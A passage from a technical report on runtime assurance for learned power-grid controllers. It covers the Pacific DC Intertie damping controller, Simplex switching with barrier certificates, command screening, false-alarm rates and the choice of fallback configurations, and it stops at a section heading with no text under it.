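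The measurements come from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report the angle of the grid's voltage 60 times a second with satellite time stamps. *The Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller* (Pierre, Wilches-Bernal and colleagues, 2018) reports an average delay of 82 milliseconds from measurement to action. That is about 12 degrees of a 0.4-hertz cycle, which hardly matters. In a 3-hertz cycle it would be almost 90 degrees, and a push that comes a quarter of a cycle late no longer damps the oscillation. Late data can therefore make a helpful controller harmful even when its control law has no fault.

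#### Sixteen instances and three supervisors

In the original design, four PMUs in the north and four in the south form 16 pairs. Pierre and colleagues run a separate copy of the control law, called an instance, for each pair. All 16 instances calculate a command every cycle, and the controller sends the one from the highest-ranked valid pair. A problem with one measurement disables only the instances that use it. The controller shuts down if no valid instance is left and resumes when one returns.

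The instances sometimes produce different commands. *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the controller with 12 pairs. This version halves the gain when it uses certain northern measurements. Switching pairs could then change a command from 80 megawatts to 40, so the controller also uses bumpless transfer for these switches.

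Three hardware platforms supervise the controller.

| Platform | What it monitors | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time controller | Data quality, delays, grid conditions, oscillations above 1 hertz | With each sample, though some checks wait for a problem to persist |
| Separate server | Whether the line follows the commands, and whether the controller still adds damping | Many seconds to a few minutes |
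| Watchdog circuit | Regular "heartbeat" signals from both computers, and the emergency stop | Within a preset time |

The real-time checks disable an instance if a PMU reports a fault or has lost accurate time, if data arrive too late, if the northern and southern delays differ too much, or if time stamps run backwards. When a PMU stops sending data, the controller repeats that PMU's last data for a set number of samples and then disables the instance.

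Very abnormal grid conditions, such as a frequency below 59 hertz, also disable an instance. The controller checks the frequency difference and the voltage angle between north and south as well. Damping may therefore disappear when the grid is under severe stress, but the designers evidently preferred that to letting the controller act in conditions far from those it was built for. A sustained oscillation above 1 hertz, outside the range the controller is supposed to influence, also disables the instance.

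The server performs slower calculations, such as comparing the commands with the power flowing on the line to detect whether another control system has delayed or scaled them. The design also adds a small sine wave to the command and measures the grid's response, to check that the controller is still pushing at the right moment in each swing. Early research suggested that this check takes one to three minutes, far too long to catch a fast failure. Parts of the server's software were still under development after the first closed-loop tests.

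Either software or hardware can shut off the controller's output. In a software shutdown, the controller ramps its command to zero, changing it by no more than a set number of megawatts per sample at 60 samples a second. The hardware shutdown does not depend on either computer. If a heartbeat signal stops or someone presses the emergency stop button, the watchdog circuit opens a relay that disconnects the controller's signal, and the voltage received by the line's own control system then ramps to zero. The software also ramps down its command as a second safeguard.

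Reconnecting the controller is deliberately harder than disconnecting it. An operator needs a physical key to turn it on, and the controller waits until its command is close to zero before connecting.

#### What the tests found

In the 0.25-hertz simulation, the grid had almost no damping of its own, and the frequency difference between north and south swung by more than 200 millihertz. The grid was much better damped during the field tests. Schoenwald and colleagues report six pairs of tests between 2016 and 2018, each with one run with the controller and one without. A large resistor in Washington State started the swings by drawing 1,400 megawatts for half a second. Without the controller, the main north-south oscillation, at about 0.4 hertz, had a damping ratio between 9.8% and 13.3%. The controller raised it by 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points.

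The exact values are uncertain because the data are noisy. For the September 2016 brake test, the earlier paper by Schoenwald and colleagues gives an increase from 11.2% to 15.7%, while *Wide-Area Damping Control Proof-of-Concept Demonstration* (Schoenwald, 2017) gives 11.5% to 16.0%. The improvement is 4.5 percentage points in both.

In one of the 2018 tests, damping rose from 9.8% to 15.8%. By the decay formula for oscillations, a swing then shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 6 seconds instead of 9.5. Losing the controller under those conditions would be a minor problem. The ramp and the relay matter most when the controller shuts down in the middle of a large swing on a poorly damped grid, but none of the listed tests covered that situation, so the evidence for it comes from simulation and design.

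The controller also ran unattended for four weeks in May and June 2018, with its limit reduced to 25 megawatts. Part of the intertie tripped and restarted twice. Schoenwald and colleagues found that the controller responded correctly and did no harm, although the benefit was hard to see at such a low limit. They recommend a gain between 9 and 12 megawatts per millihertz and expect instability at a gain near 28.

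The controller was not in regular service when the project published its results. Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues (2019), in *PDCI Damping Controller Summary of Project Achievements*, list benefits it could deliver "once operational". Two years earlier, Schoenwald had listed remaining work that included cyber security, an operator display, a unit for automatic testing, and a design for times when the line is already at its limit. There appears to be no later public report that the controller entered service.

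### How fast to withdraw the output

Pierre and colleagues let the user choose the ramp rate. For example, a limit of 0.5 megawatts per sample at 60 samples a second would allow a change of 30 megawatts per second. At that rate, removing 100 megawatts would take 3.3 seconds, and removing the controller's full 125 megawatts would take 4.2 seconds.

A limit of 0.5 megawatts per sample can apply only during a shutdown or another change of state, because a permanent limit that low would keep the controller from damping swings effectively. To damp a 0.4-hertz swing at full strength, the command has to change by up to 2π × 0.4 × 125, or 314 megawatts per second, which is more than 5 megawatts per sample.

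The right speed for withdrawal depends on what the output is doing.

**A helpful output** should be removed no faster than other equipment can replace it. If the replacement can grow by r megawatts per second, removing P megawatts should take at least P/r seconds. For example, if power plants can add 3 megawatts per second, the 300 megawatts from the batteries should be ramped down over at least 100 seconds. There is little reason to go faster, since the controller does no harm in the meantime.

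A controller that damps swings needs to be ramped down by gradually reducing its gain. Halfway through, it still provides about half of its damping, and operators can restore the gain if a swing appears. If the command instead moves in a straight line from its last value to zero, it stops responding to the swing, so the damping disappears at the start of the ramp. Reducing the gain works only while the controller and its measurements are trustworthy.

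**A stuck output** keeps doing harm while it is ramped down. If a controller is stuck at 300 megawatts in the wrong direction, a 30-second linear ramp to zero adds 4,500 megawatt-seconds of error (½ × 300 × 30). An immediate cut avoids that error but causes a sudden 300-megawatt change on the grid.

Whether that step helps depends on how long the output has been stuck. In the first seconds, the rest of the grid has not yet adjusted, so a cut removes the imbalance and is the right choice. After several minutes, AGC may have moved other power plants to compensate. If so, the power balance is correct with the faulty output included, and a cut creates a new imbalance of 300 megawatts. A ramp that AGC can follow is better in that case. After ten minutes, the fault has already delivered 180,000 megawatt-seconds of error and a 30-second ramp adds only 2.5% to that, so detecting the fault sooner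 would reduce the error far more than shortening the ramp.

**An oscillating output** that drives a swing in the grid should be stopped at once. Suppose, in a simple model of two areas joined by a line, that a lasting change of 100 megawatts in the controller's output changes the flow on the line by 100 megawatts. If the output is oscillating by 100 megawatts either side of zero, cutting it off causes a step of at most 100 megawatts, which leaves a swing of about the same size. If the controller instead keeps pushing in time with the grid's natural oscillation, each of the first few cycles adds about π × 100, or 314 megawatts, to the swing. Waiting one more cycle can therefore add about three times as much to the swing as the worst-timed cut.

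Reducing the gain gradually would be a mistake here, because the controller would keep driving the oscillation in the meantime. But only the oscillating part of the output has to stop immediately. If a battery's output swings between 200 and 400 megawatts, the switch can hold it at the average of 300 and then ramp it down at a speed that other equipment can follow.

It is not always obvious whether an oscillating output is helpful. In the 1970s, Bonneville engineers experimented with an earlier damping control on the same intertie, using a local measurement of power flow. According to Schoenwald and colleagues, the control considerably improved the damping of the slow north-south swings but made a faster oscillation worse, a main reason it never went into production. Engineers who had looked only at the slow swings would have classed the control as helpful and either ramped it down gently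 or left it running.

### Cutting first or ramping first

The case for cutting off the output immediately is strongest when the controller may be faulty. A ramp calculated by a faulty controller may never finish, or may go the wrong way. An immediate cut needs only a relay, and it stops the harm even if nobody knows what went wrong. It is also easier to test, because a relay has fewer possible behaviors than a ramp that can start from any value.

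People who prefer to ramp first can point to false alarms. Let p be the probability that the output really is harmful when the alarm sounds. Let H be the extra harm from ramping out a faulty controller instead of cutting it off, and S the extra harm from cutting off a healthy one instead of ramping it out. On average, cutting is better if

p × H > (1 − p) × S

If a needless cut does four times as much extra harm as a slow response to a real fault, cutting first makes sense only when more than 80% of alarms are correct. The type of alarm gives some idea of how likely it is to be correct. Many of the intertie controller's checks detect missing or late data. The last command before such an alarm was probably sound, so a ramp is suitable. An alarm for an oscillation that the controller is driving is much stronger evidence that the output is harmful.

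Engineers can combine a cutoff with a ramp, as the intertie's hardware does. Its relay cuts the controller's authority immediately, while the signal sent to the line ramps to zero. A stuck or compromised computer cannot interfere with the ramp, and the grid does not receive a step change. This arrangement is probably the best default for a learned controller, provided that the ramp circuit has its own power supply and can switch to an immediate cut when the controller's last output was clearly harmful.

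Limiting the controller's authority makes the choice between cutting off, ramping down and holding its output less important. During the four unattended weeks, zeroing the intertie controller's command could not have caused a step larger than 25 megawatts, less than 1% of the line's rating. The same approach would suit a learned controller's first months in service, though the controller would provide less benefit while the limit is in force.

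## Deciding when to switch to the baseline controller

An automatic system needs a test, which engineers call the switching condition, to determine when to cut, ramp down or hold a controller's output. The test has to work on a controller whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and for fast events it has to produce a result within milliseconds. The evidence on such tests comes from mathematical proofs and simulations. No utility appears to have published results from using an automatic switching condition for a learned controller on its own grid.

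### The Simplex architecture

Many published designs build on the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s to upgrade control software while the equipment kept running. It combines an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller, which in a grid would be the adaptive one, performs better than the baseline controller, but nobody has proved that it is safe. Engineers have verified in advance that the baseline controller keeps the system safe starting from any recoverable state.

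The decision module sits between the two controllers and the equipment. In every control period, the fixed interval between commands, it receives the latest measurements and the adaptive controller's proposed action. It then either passes that action on or gives control to the baseline controller. Safety depends only on the baseline controller and the decision module, so the adaptive controller can be a neural network of any size, and engineers can replace it without repeating the safety proof.

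Because a safe state may no longer be recoverable, the decision module has to check that the next state is recoverable, not merely safe.

### From a barrier certificate to a switching condition

One way to decide when to switch is to calculate every state the grid could reach within the next control period, and switch unless the baseline controller could recover from all of them. That calculation is slow, so Damare and colleagues replace it with a much faster one, which they derive from the barrier certificate h(x).

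Wherever h is positive, the baseline controller can safely take over. The exact requirement while that controller is running is

dh/dt ≥ −σ(h)

where σ is a function that increases with h and equals zero when h does. So h may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to stop falling by the time it reaches zero. To find a suitable h, the researchers start from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases over time under the baseline controller. An optimisation program then enlarges the region that the function covers, step by step, while keeping it within the voltage limits.

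The switching condition follows in four steps, where x is the current state, u is the action the adaptive controller proposes, and η is the length of the control period.

1. The decision module predicts the value of h at the end of the period from its present value and its rates of change:

   ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + h′(x, u) × η + h″(x, u) × η²/2 + …

   The sum stops after n terms beyond the first. It depends on u because the action influences how the state moves.

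2. Cutting the sum short causes an error. The error can be no larger than

   λ(u) = the largest value of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| × ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!

   over all admissible states, meaning those within the operating limits that engineers set for each variable. The true value of h is therefore at least ĥ − λ.

3. This bound holds only if the state stays admissible during the whole period. The researchers calculate how far each variable can move in one period and shrink the admissible range by that amount. A state inside the smaller range cannot leave the full range before the next check.

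4. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or if x lies outside the smaller range.

This rule keeps the system safe if it starts in a recoverable state, and the proof goes period by period. Suppose the present state is recoverable. If the condition is false, the state will still be recoverable at the end of the period, so the adaptive controller can keep running until then. If the condition is true, the baseline controller takes over immediately, from a state it can handle.

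The earlier example of a self-feeding deviation, dx/dt = 0.5x + u, illustrates the condition. The weaker baseline controller could recover from deviations below 2, and its certificate was h = 4 − x². Suppose the adaptive controller fails and pushes at full strength in the wrong direction, so u = 2. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, one term beyond the first, and admissible deviations of up to 5, the error bound λ is 0.315.

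| Deviation now | h now | Predicted h | Predicted h minus λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 1.44 | 0.54 | 0.23 | Adaptive controller continues |
| 1.89 | 0.44 | −0.67 | −0.99 | Baseline controller takes over |

One more period under the faulty controller would have increased the deviation to 2.19, too large for the baseline controller to correct. The condition can also trigger a switch slightly too early. From a deviation of 1.70, one period under the faulty controller would increase it to 1.99, which is still just recoverable. But the prediction minus the error bound is −0.17, so the decision module switches.

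### The microgrid experiment

Damare and colleagues tested their condition in the real-time simulator RTDS, on a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The controllers regulate the voltage of the solar inverter, with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds. The voltage should stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts, so its upper limit is 0.4944 kilovolts.

The researchers tested how early the switch acts using a dummy controller that steadily drives the voltage up. They ran it 100 times with only the solar panels connected. On average, the decision module switched at 0.4921 kilovolts, 0.46% below the limit, after 127.4 control periods. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 periods, about three periods (nine thousandths of a second) later. Switching this late gives the adaptive controller as much freedom as possible, but leaves no time for a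 person, or even a second measurement, to confirm the decision.

The researchers then compared the neural network with the baseline droop controller, using 100 starting states for each version of the microgrid.

| Sources in the microgrid | Time to settle, neural | Time to settle, droop | Average error afterwards, neural | Average error afterwards, droop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
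| Solar and diesel, on their own | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Solar, diesel and battery, on their own | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The neural controller settles roughly 30% faster than the droop controller, with about a quarter of the error. But the droop controller's largest average error is only 0.12% of the target voltage, so a needless switch in this microgrid would do little harm.

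The decision module never had to intervene in these runs. The training had heavily penalised any action that would trigger the switch. To provoke a failure, the researchers searched for near-ordinary starting states in which the neural controller proposes a dangerous action. From 100,000 states, they found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in the three microgrids. All of them led to a voltage violation when the neural controller ran alone, but none did when the decision module could switch. These cases support the switch more strongly than the dummy controller does, because ordinary testing could easily miss such rare failures.

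### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on an accurate model of the microgrid, so Damare and colleagues compared that model with the more detailed RTDS simulation under the baseline controller. With only the solar panels connected, the voltages differed by 0.04% on average and 0.08% at most. With all three sources, the largest difference was 0.21%. These gaps are smaller than the 0.46% by which the switch stayed below the limit, but the theorem does not account for them. RTDS is also a simulation, and real equipment may differ from the model by more.

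The decision module also needs the true state as input. The researchers leave noise and other uncertainty to future work. In the example with the faulty controller, suppose the deviation is 1.8 but a sensor reads 1.6. The decision module lets the adaptive controller continue, and one period later the deviation is 2.10, from which the baseline controller cannot recover.

The neural network ran on an off-campus computer, and its replies took 4.34 milliseconds, which is longer than a control period, so each action arrived one period late. This delay should not undermine the proof, because the decision module runs inside the simulator and checks each action against the state when the action arrives. But late measurements at the decision module would undermine the proof, because they have the same effect as a sensor error.

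*A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025) is an extended version of the work that relaxes two of its restrictions. It covers equipment that changes between modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges, while the original experiments kept the battery in one mode. It also works with an approximate model, as long as engineers know a bound on the model's error. On average, the method still switches only a few control periods before a violation. On a real grid, the error bound is likely to be the hard part, since an unexpected line outage can change the dynamics by more than any bound engineers estimated beforehand.

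### Screening each command with a fast simulation

The certificates in the microgrid study are polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms for one, two and three energy sources. Calculating a certificate for a regional grid would be a far larger task. Shamseldein's model of the north-eastern North American grid has 48 generators and 233 lines, and its learned controller receives about 700 measured values. Shamseldein's design runs two quick tests on every command instead of proving anything about the fallback.

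The learned controller proposes new power targets for the generators every tenth of a second, and each proposal must pass two tests. The first test estimates how the flow on each line would change, using sensitivities (the megawatts a line gains for each megawatt added at a given generator). It takes about 2 milliseconds and rejects the proposal if any line would exceed its emergency rating. For a change of 300 megawatts, the largest error in the estimated flows was 3.3 megawatts, so the estimates seem accurate enough for this test. The second test treats the whole grid as one large generator and solves the swing equation to predict the frequency over the next second. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 hertz or change faster than 0.5 hertz per second. If either test rejects the proposal, the generators receive the command from automatic generation control (AGC)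 instead.

In the main evaluation of 22 runs, each 40 seconds long, the tests rejected 0.78% of the proposals. But the rate depended heavily on how well the policy matched the grid. The policy had trained for a grid with an inertia constant of about 3.1 seconds. In a separate series of experiments, the tests rejected 1.6% of proposals at that inertia and 11.5% at 2.1 seconds. At 4.1 and 5.2 seconds, they rejected 99.9%, so the AGC was effectively running the grid. More inertia makes frequency easier to control, but Shamseldein attributes the high rejection rate to the policy being specific to the grid it trained on.

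Retraining also changed the rejection rate. Versions trained on different shares of the data had between 0% and 16.4% of their proposals rejected, with no clear pattern, and another retrained version had 95% to 100% rejected. A low rejection rate for one version is therefore poor evidence that the next version's rate will be low.

These tests check only whether the frequency is predicted to stay within its limits for one second. Recoverability also requires that the AGC could keep it there afterwards. The AGC is a sensible fallback because operators have decades of experience with it, but nobody has verified it for every state in which the screen might switch to it.

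#### Oscillations that the screen cannot detect

The second test models the grid as a single large generator, so it cannot detect one region oscillating against another, as Shamseldein acknowledges. The combined grid's frequency can look steady while power surges back and forth between New York and New England, and the screen would let through commands that made the surges worse.

The study's stability analysis suggests that the gap matters. In the original grid, the main oscillation between areas has a frequency of 1.87 hertz and a damping ratio of 0.98% without a controller. The AGC raises the damping ratio to 2.22%, while the learned controller leaves it at 0.98%. By the decay formula for oscillations, a swing's amplitude would take about 6 seconds to halve with the learned controller, compared with 2.7 seconds under the AGC.

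There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, the analysis approximates each controller by its response to small changes, and Shamseldein notes that it cannot capture how the learned policy uses the last 3.2 seconds of measurements, although the damping measured in the simulated runs was also lower with the learned controller (0.19% against 0.51%). Second, the simulated AGC acts every tenth of a second. A real AGC sends signals every few seconds and could hardly damp a swing that repeats about every half second, so its apparent advantage may not exist in practice. Even with these caveats, neither the screen nor its fallback can be relied on to control this kind of oscillation. A separate damping monitor would have to do that, and Shamseldein plans to add one.

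The equipment-failure tests gave usable results for all 20 generator outages but only one of 20 line outages, because the power-flow software failed to find a solution for the others. Delayed and corrupted measurements remain untested. These gaps matter because line outages and bad data are among the most likely reasons a controller would need a fallback.

### A shield for switching power lines

Malik applies a similar check to congestion. The learned policy relieves overloaded lines by changing the grid's topology, the pattern of connections between lines. According to the implementation details, it can disconnect one line at a time or do nothing. Before each action, a runtime shield simulates the grid one step ahead and vetoes the action if any line would exceed 98% of its thermal limit. The grid then does nothing for that step. (The paper's theoretical part describes a different fallback,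 a search for the safe action closest to the one proposed.)

The shield was least successful when the grid was already under stress. In 20 simulated episodes with a forced line outage, the policy without a shield survived 50 of 200 steps on average, and the most heavily loaded line peaked at 121% of its limit. With the shield, the policy survived 158 steps, but the peak was still 114%, even though the shield vetoed about 24 actions per episode.

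A probable reason is that the outage itself had overloaded the remaining lines. Vetoing a bad action and doing nothing instead does not remove the overload. The check evaluates only the proposed action, so it does not establish that the fallback is any better. In Simplex terms, "do nothing" is an unverified baseline controller, and after an outage its recoverable region may be empty.

A redesigned policy that chooses among broader goals survived all 200 steps with the shield, with a peak loading of 85%. The shield vetoed only one action every four episodes, so the policy accounts for most of this result. Malik also tested the policies on a larger grid without retraining them. That test was too easy to show whether the shield helps, because the simple policy survived every step without any shield and its peak loading of 88% was almost the same as the full system's 87%.

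### Checking a backup plan at run time

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers have to prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe. For a nonlinear system such as a grid, no general method exists for constructing such a controller together with its switching condition. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking a specific plan at each step instead of proving something about every possible state. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under software control.)

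The adaptive controller proposes a command. The baseline controller works out a sequence of commands that starts with that proposal and ends in a state where the system can safely remain. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If every state is acceptable, the module stores the sequence as the new backup plan and carries out the proposed command. If the check fails or takes too long, the module discards the new sequence and carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

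The system is safe as long as it starts with a valid plan and the decision module never approves a bad one. The module always holds a plan it has already checked, so neither controller has to be correct. The system also stays safe if a controller freezes or loops endlessly, because the module stops waiting after a set time. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the adaptive controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the other two components work as well as possible. This second result matters because the safety result would also hold for a module that rejected everything.

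For the batteries supplying 300 megawatts in the earlier example, a suitable backup plan is the 100-second ramp to zero, which takes 15,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, or about 4.2 megawatt-hours. Whenever the adaptive controller commands more power, the module checks whether enough energy would remain for the ramp. If not, it starts the stored ramp while the batteries can still complete it. Because the module directly checks what a safe withdrawal requires, no one needs to map the recoverable region in advance.

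Applying this to a whole grid would be harder, because a grid cannot safely stop. The plan has to end in a state that stays acceptable as demand and weather change, so the simulation has to cover a range of possible disturbances. These calculations are slow and require an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider that requirement excessive, since conventional control theory also relies on accurate models. Their case studies involve groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, not power grids, so it is unclear whether the checks would be fast enough for grid control.

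### Simpler triggers

There can also be reason to distrust a controller before it proposes anything dangerous. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that learned components report an "unknown" or degraded status when data are missing or inconsistent, or when uncertainty is too high. Their paper is a research agenda mainly about vehicles and drones, but the same signals are available in a grid. They take little computation and don't require a model of the recoverable region.

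Stale data are the easiest problem to detect. Each measurement carries a time stamp, and the controller is disabled when the newest measurement is too old, as in the Pacific DC Intertie controller. This check fails if old values keep arriving with new time stamps. A second test should therefore look for values that have stopped changing, because live power measurements always fluctuate a little. This test would probably have exposed TenneT Germany's frozen line measurements within minutes instead of two days.

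A range check rejects impossible values, such as a reading of 60 megawatts from a 50-megawatt solar plant. Engineers can apply it to the controller's commands as well as its measurements. Many sensor failures produce errors within the plausible range, and the check misses these.

Detecting an unfamiliar state is more difficult. The usual approach is to measure how far current conditions are from the training data, including how they combine, since high solar output and low demand may each be common but new in combination. But distance from the training data does not reliably indicate danger. Damare and colleagues tested a neural controller, trained with solar panels alone, in a microgrid that also had a diesel generator. Its average error was 4.7 times larger than in the solar-only setting, yet the voltage settled correctly in all 100 runs. Switching to the baseline because the conditions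 were unfamiliar would have brought little benefit.

A test that only compares inertia with the training range can also miss a problem. Shamseldein's training data included inertia constants from 3 to 8 seconds, so a constant of 5.2 seconds would have passed, but the screen rejected 99.9% of proposals at that value.

Some designs instead use the amount of data collected as the measure of uncertainty. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies linear systems that switch between modes with initially unknown dynamics. A fallback controller runs each mode until the algorithm has collected enough data in that mode to guarantee that the learned controller is stable. This reverses the usual order, in which the learned controller runs first. The amount of data required grows as a fixed power of the logarithm of time, so the fallback runs for only a small and shrinking share of the time. The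 approach suits a grid controller facing a new network configuration, but real grids are not linear and the result is purely theoretical.

The last of the simple triggers compares the controller or the grid with a reference model. One version predicts how the grid should respond to a command and raises an alarm if the measured response keeps differing from the prediction. The cause could be a faulty sensor, a change in the grid or equipment that fails to carry out commands, so the alarm does not show that the policy is at fault. Another version compares the adaptive controller's command with the one the baseline controller would give. These should often differ, or the adaptive controller would serve no purpose. At the solar plant, the learned controller absorbed 12 Mvar where the fixed curve would have absorbed 3, and it was controlling the plant better than the curve would have.

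None of these triggers shows whether the baseline controller can take over, so a sound design would combine them with a recoverability check. If data are stale, for example, the system would hand over only to a controller that can operate without those data.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate test produces false alarms if it runs often enough. A controller that checks its switching condition every 4 seconds makes 7.9 million checks a year. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the controller switches off needlessly about eight times a year. With a check every 3.2 milliseconds, the microgrid's control period, the same false-alarm rate would cause about 27 needless switches a day.

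Real faults are rare, so most alarms may be false. If the controller develops a genuine fault once every two years and the test always catches it, about 16 of every 17 alarms are false. In the earlier example, an immediate cut made sense only if more than 80% of alarms were correct. To reach 80%, the test could give only one false alarm every eight years, or one in about 63 million checks.

Demonstrating such a rate would take a long time. If N independent checks produce no false alarm, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in 63 million, they would need about 190 million checks without a false alarm, which would take 24 years at one site or a year at 24 similar sites. They could collect this evidence in shadow mode, in which a controller runs on live data but its output does not reach the equipment. A new version of the policy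 might still require them to start again.

Raising the alarm threshold slightly can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose an alarm sounds when the predicted voltage exceeds the measured voltage by more than the threshold, and the normal prediction error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1%. With a check every 4 seconds, a threshold of 0.4% gives about 250 false alarms a year, and a threshold of 0.5% gives about two. Real errors are extreme more often than a bell curve predicts, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. A higher threshold also delays the detection of real faults.

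Requiring two failed checks in a row before switching reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. If each check had a one-in-a-million chance of failing falsely, two false failures in a row would happen only once in many thousands of years. But a broken sensor or an unusual weather pattern can make every check fail for an hour, so the real gain is much smaller. Using separate sensors for the two checks is better because a single broken sensor then can't cause both failures. Waiting for a second failure suits a slow trigger, such as gradually drifting predictions, but not the barrier condition, which in the microgrid left only nine milliseconds before a violation.

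False alarms are also likely to cluster during disturbances, when measurements change quickly, models are less accurate, and the grid enters states that the training data did not cover. The grid may most need a working adaptive controller at these times, so an average of eight needless switches a year is a poor measure of the harm they would do.

Other designs check each command individually. In Shamseldein's design, a rejection replaces one command for a tenth of a second, and the learned controller can act again at the next step. A rejection rate of 0.78% at ten commands a second amounts to about 280 rejections an hour. Some of those may be needless, but each has little effect if the two controllers' commands are similar. If the commands are far apart, frequent rejections would make the generators' targets jump back and forth, and a lasting switch would be gentler on the equipment.

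The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how well the baseline controller performs. In the microgrid, droop control held the voltage almost as well as the neural network, so engineers could use a sensitive trigger. If the baseline is much worse than the controller it replaces, they have to accept a less sensitive trigger or find a better baseline.

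## Choosing the fixed configuration to fall back to

Engineers have to choose what takes over from an adaptive controller before anything fails, and then keep checking that the choice still suits the grid. No utility appears to have published how it does this for a learned controller. The best field evidence comes from the Iberian blackout of April 2025, in which fixed operating modes of conventional equipment played a part. (The numbers in the worked examples are invented.)

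### What a fallback must satisfy

A usable fallback meets four requirements.

1. It is stable on the grid as it is now. Settings that suit a strongly connected grid can cause oscillations after a line outage, so last year's stability study may no longer apply.
2. The equipment can reach it from the present state, which means that the grid is inside the recoverable region.
3. It works without the failed controller's data and software. A volt-var curve stored in the inverters passes this test, because each inverter measures its own voltage. A standby AGC that runs on the same server and reads the same measurements does not.
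4. It lasts as long as the repair takes. Batteries that supply 300 megawatts from a store of 600 megawatt-hours run for two hours, while diagnosing, retraining and retesting a policy could take weeks.

A sequence of fallbacks can meet the last requirement. The batteries only have to last until power plants take over, provided those plants can run until the repair is complete.

### From the last approved policy to manual operation

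The fallbacks that keep most of the adaptive controller's performance also tend to share the most with the system that failed.

Reinstalling the last approved policy keeps the most of the AI controller's abilities. It works if a recent update caused the problem, which is plausible because versions can behave very differently. In Shamseldein's simulations, safety checks rejected under 1% of one version's proposals and at least 95% of another's. But the older policy uses the same sensors, computers and network, so it won't help with a broken sensor or an intruder. It may also fail in the same unfamiliar grid conditions as the newer policy.

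A conventional controller, such as automatic generation control (AGC) or a volt-var curve, still responds to the grid and can run indefinitely. It needs settings that suit the present grid, a starting point close to the live output and, ideally, its own measurements. At the inertia levels where Shamseldein's checks rejected 99.9% of the learned controller's proposals, AGC provided nearly all the control, and the accumulated area control error was 0.12 to 0.13 megawatt-seconds. The error was less than 0.01 megawatt-seconds where the learned controller provided most of the control.

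This is limited reassurance, because the simulator forces generation and consumption to balance at every step, which keeps the frequency near 60 hertz under either controller. In another series of runs, in which AGC again replaced almost all proposals, the error grew from 0.12 to 2.8 megawatt-seconds as the control interval lengthened from 0.05 seconds to one second, which is still shorter than the several seconds between real AGC signals.

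Fixed set-points are values that engineers approved in advance, such as 8 Mvar of absorption at midday and none at night. They need no live measurements, which helps when the sensors are at fault, but they don't respond to changes in grid conditions. Each one therefore needs an expiry time, which engineers can calculate the same way as the time limit on a held output. When it expires, a timer should move the equipment to another fallback.

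Conservative limits reduce the grid's need for the controller. Each megawatt that the 50-megawatt solar plant exports raises the voltage there by 0.15%. If the voltage is nominal when the plant exports nothing, a cap that cuts its output from 40 to 30 megawatts keeps the voltage 4.5% above nominal, inside the 5% limit, without any reactive power control.

Whether manual operation is feasible depends on how many decisions people have to make and how quickly. An adaptive controller that revises the settings of 40 devices every five minutes makes 480 adjustments an hour, far more than a control room could make by hand. Even a lower number can be a burden. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that Spanish operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control on the morning of the Iberian blackout. The review, sponsored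 by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, warns that this can impair operators' awareness of the situation. Rapid switching can also outpace their analysis software, which often runs only every five or ten minutes.

The fallback to try first depends on the suspected cause of the failure. After a bad update, operators can try the last approved policy. If they suspect an intruder, they should skip every fallback that runs on the same network as the controller.

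### Fallbacks for five functions

The holding times in this table are rough engineering judgements, not measurements.

| Function | Fallback | What the grid loses | How long it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant voltage control | Volt-var curve stored in the inverters | Coordination between plants, adjustment to the weather | Indefinitely, with a new check when the network changes |
| AGC | Conventional AGC, or droop control with manual dispatch if central measurements fail | Some accuracy with AGC, automatic return to target frequency with droop | Indefinitely with AGC, minutes to hours with droop, depending on reserves |
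| Damping control | Lower power flow on the corridor, with stabilisers on generators | Transfer capacity | As long as other plants can replace the power |
| Adaptive protection relays | Stored setting group that matches the present network | Fine adjustment to changing conditions | Until the network layout changes |
| Topology control | Present layout, with prepared changes to generator output | Cheap relief of overloaded lines | Until the next outage or large shift in demand |

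Protection relays open a breaker when they detect a short circuit, often by comparing the current with a threshold. Many can store several sets of thresholds and delays, called setting groups, and an adaptive scheme selects or recalculates them as the grid changes. Suppose a short circuit draws 5,000 amperes while a local grid is connected to the main grid, but only 600 when inverters supply the local grid alone. A relay with a threshold of 1,000 amperes detects the short circuit while the connection is closed but not once it opens. The relay should therefore choose its fallback settings according to the connection's state, read directly from the connection's breaker rather than from the adaptive scheme that has just failed.

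Damping control has no static substitute, so operators have to lower the power flow and rely on power system stabilisers for the damping still needed. Maio explains in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that these devices add a signal to a generator's voltage regulator to counteract swings. Planners have to check that generators have stabilisers, because EPRI notes that some large ones in Spain do not.

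For topology control, keeping the current layout is adequate only while no line is overloaded. In Malik's simulations, doing nothing after an outage often left lines overloaded, so the table also includes prepared changes to generator output.

### Why static does not mean safe

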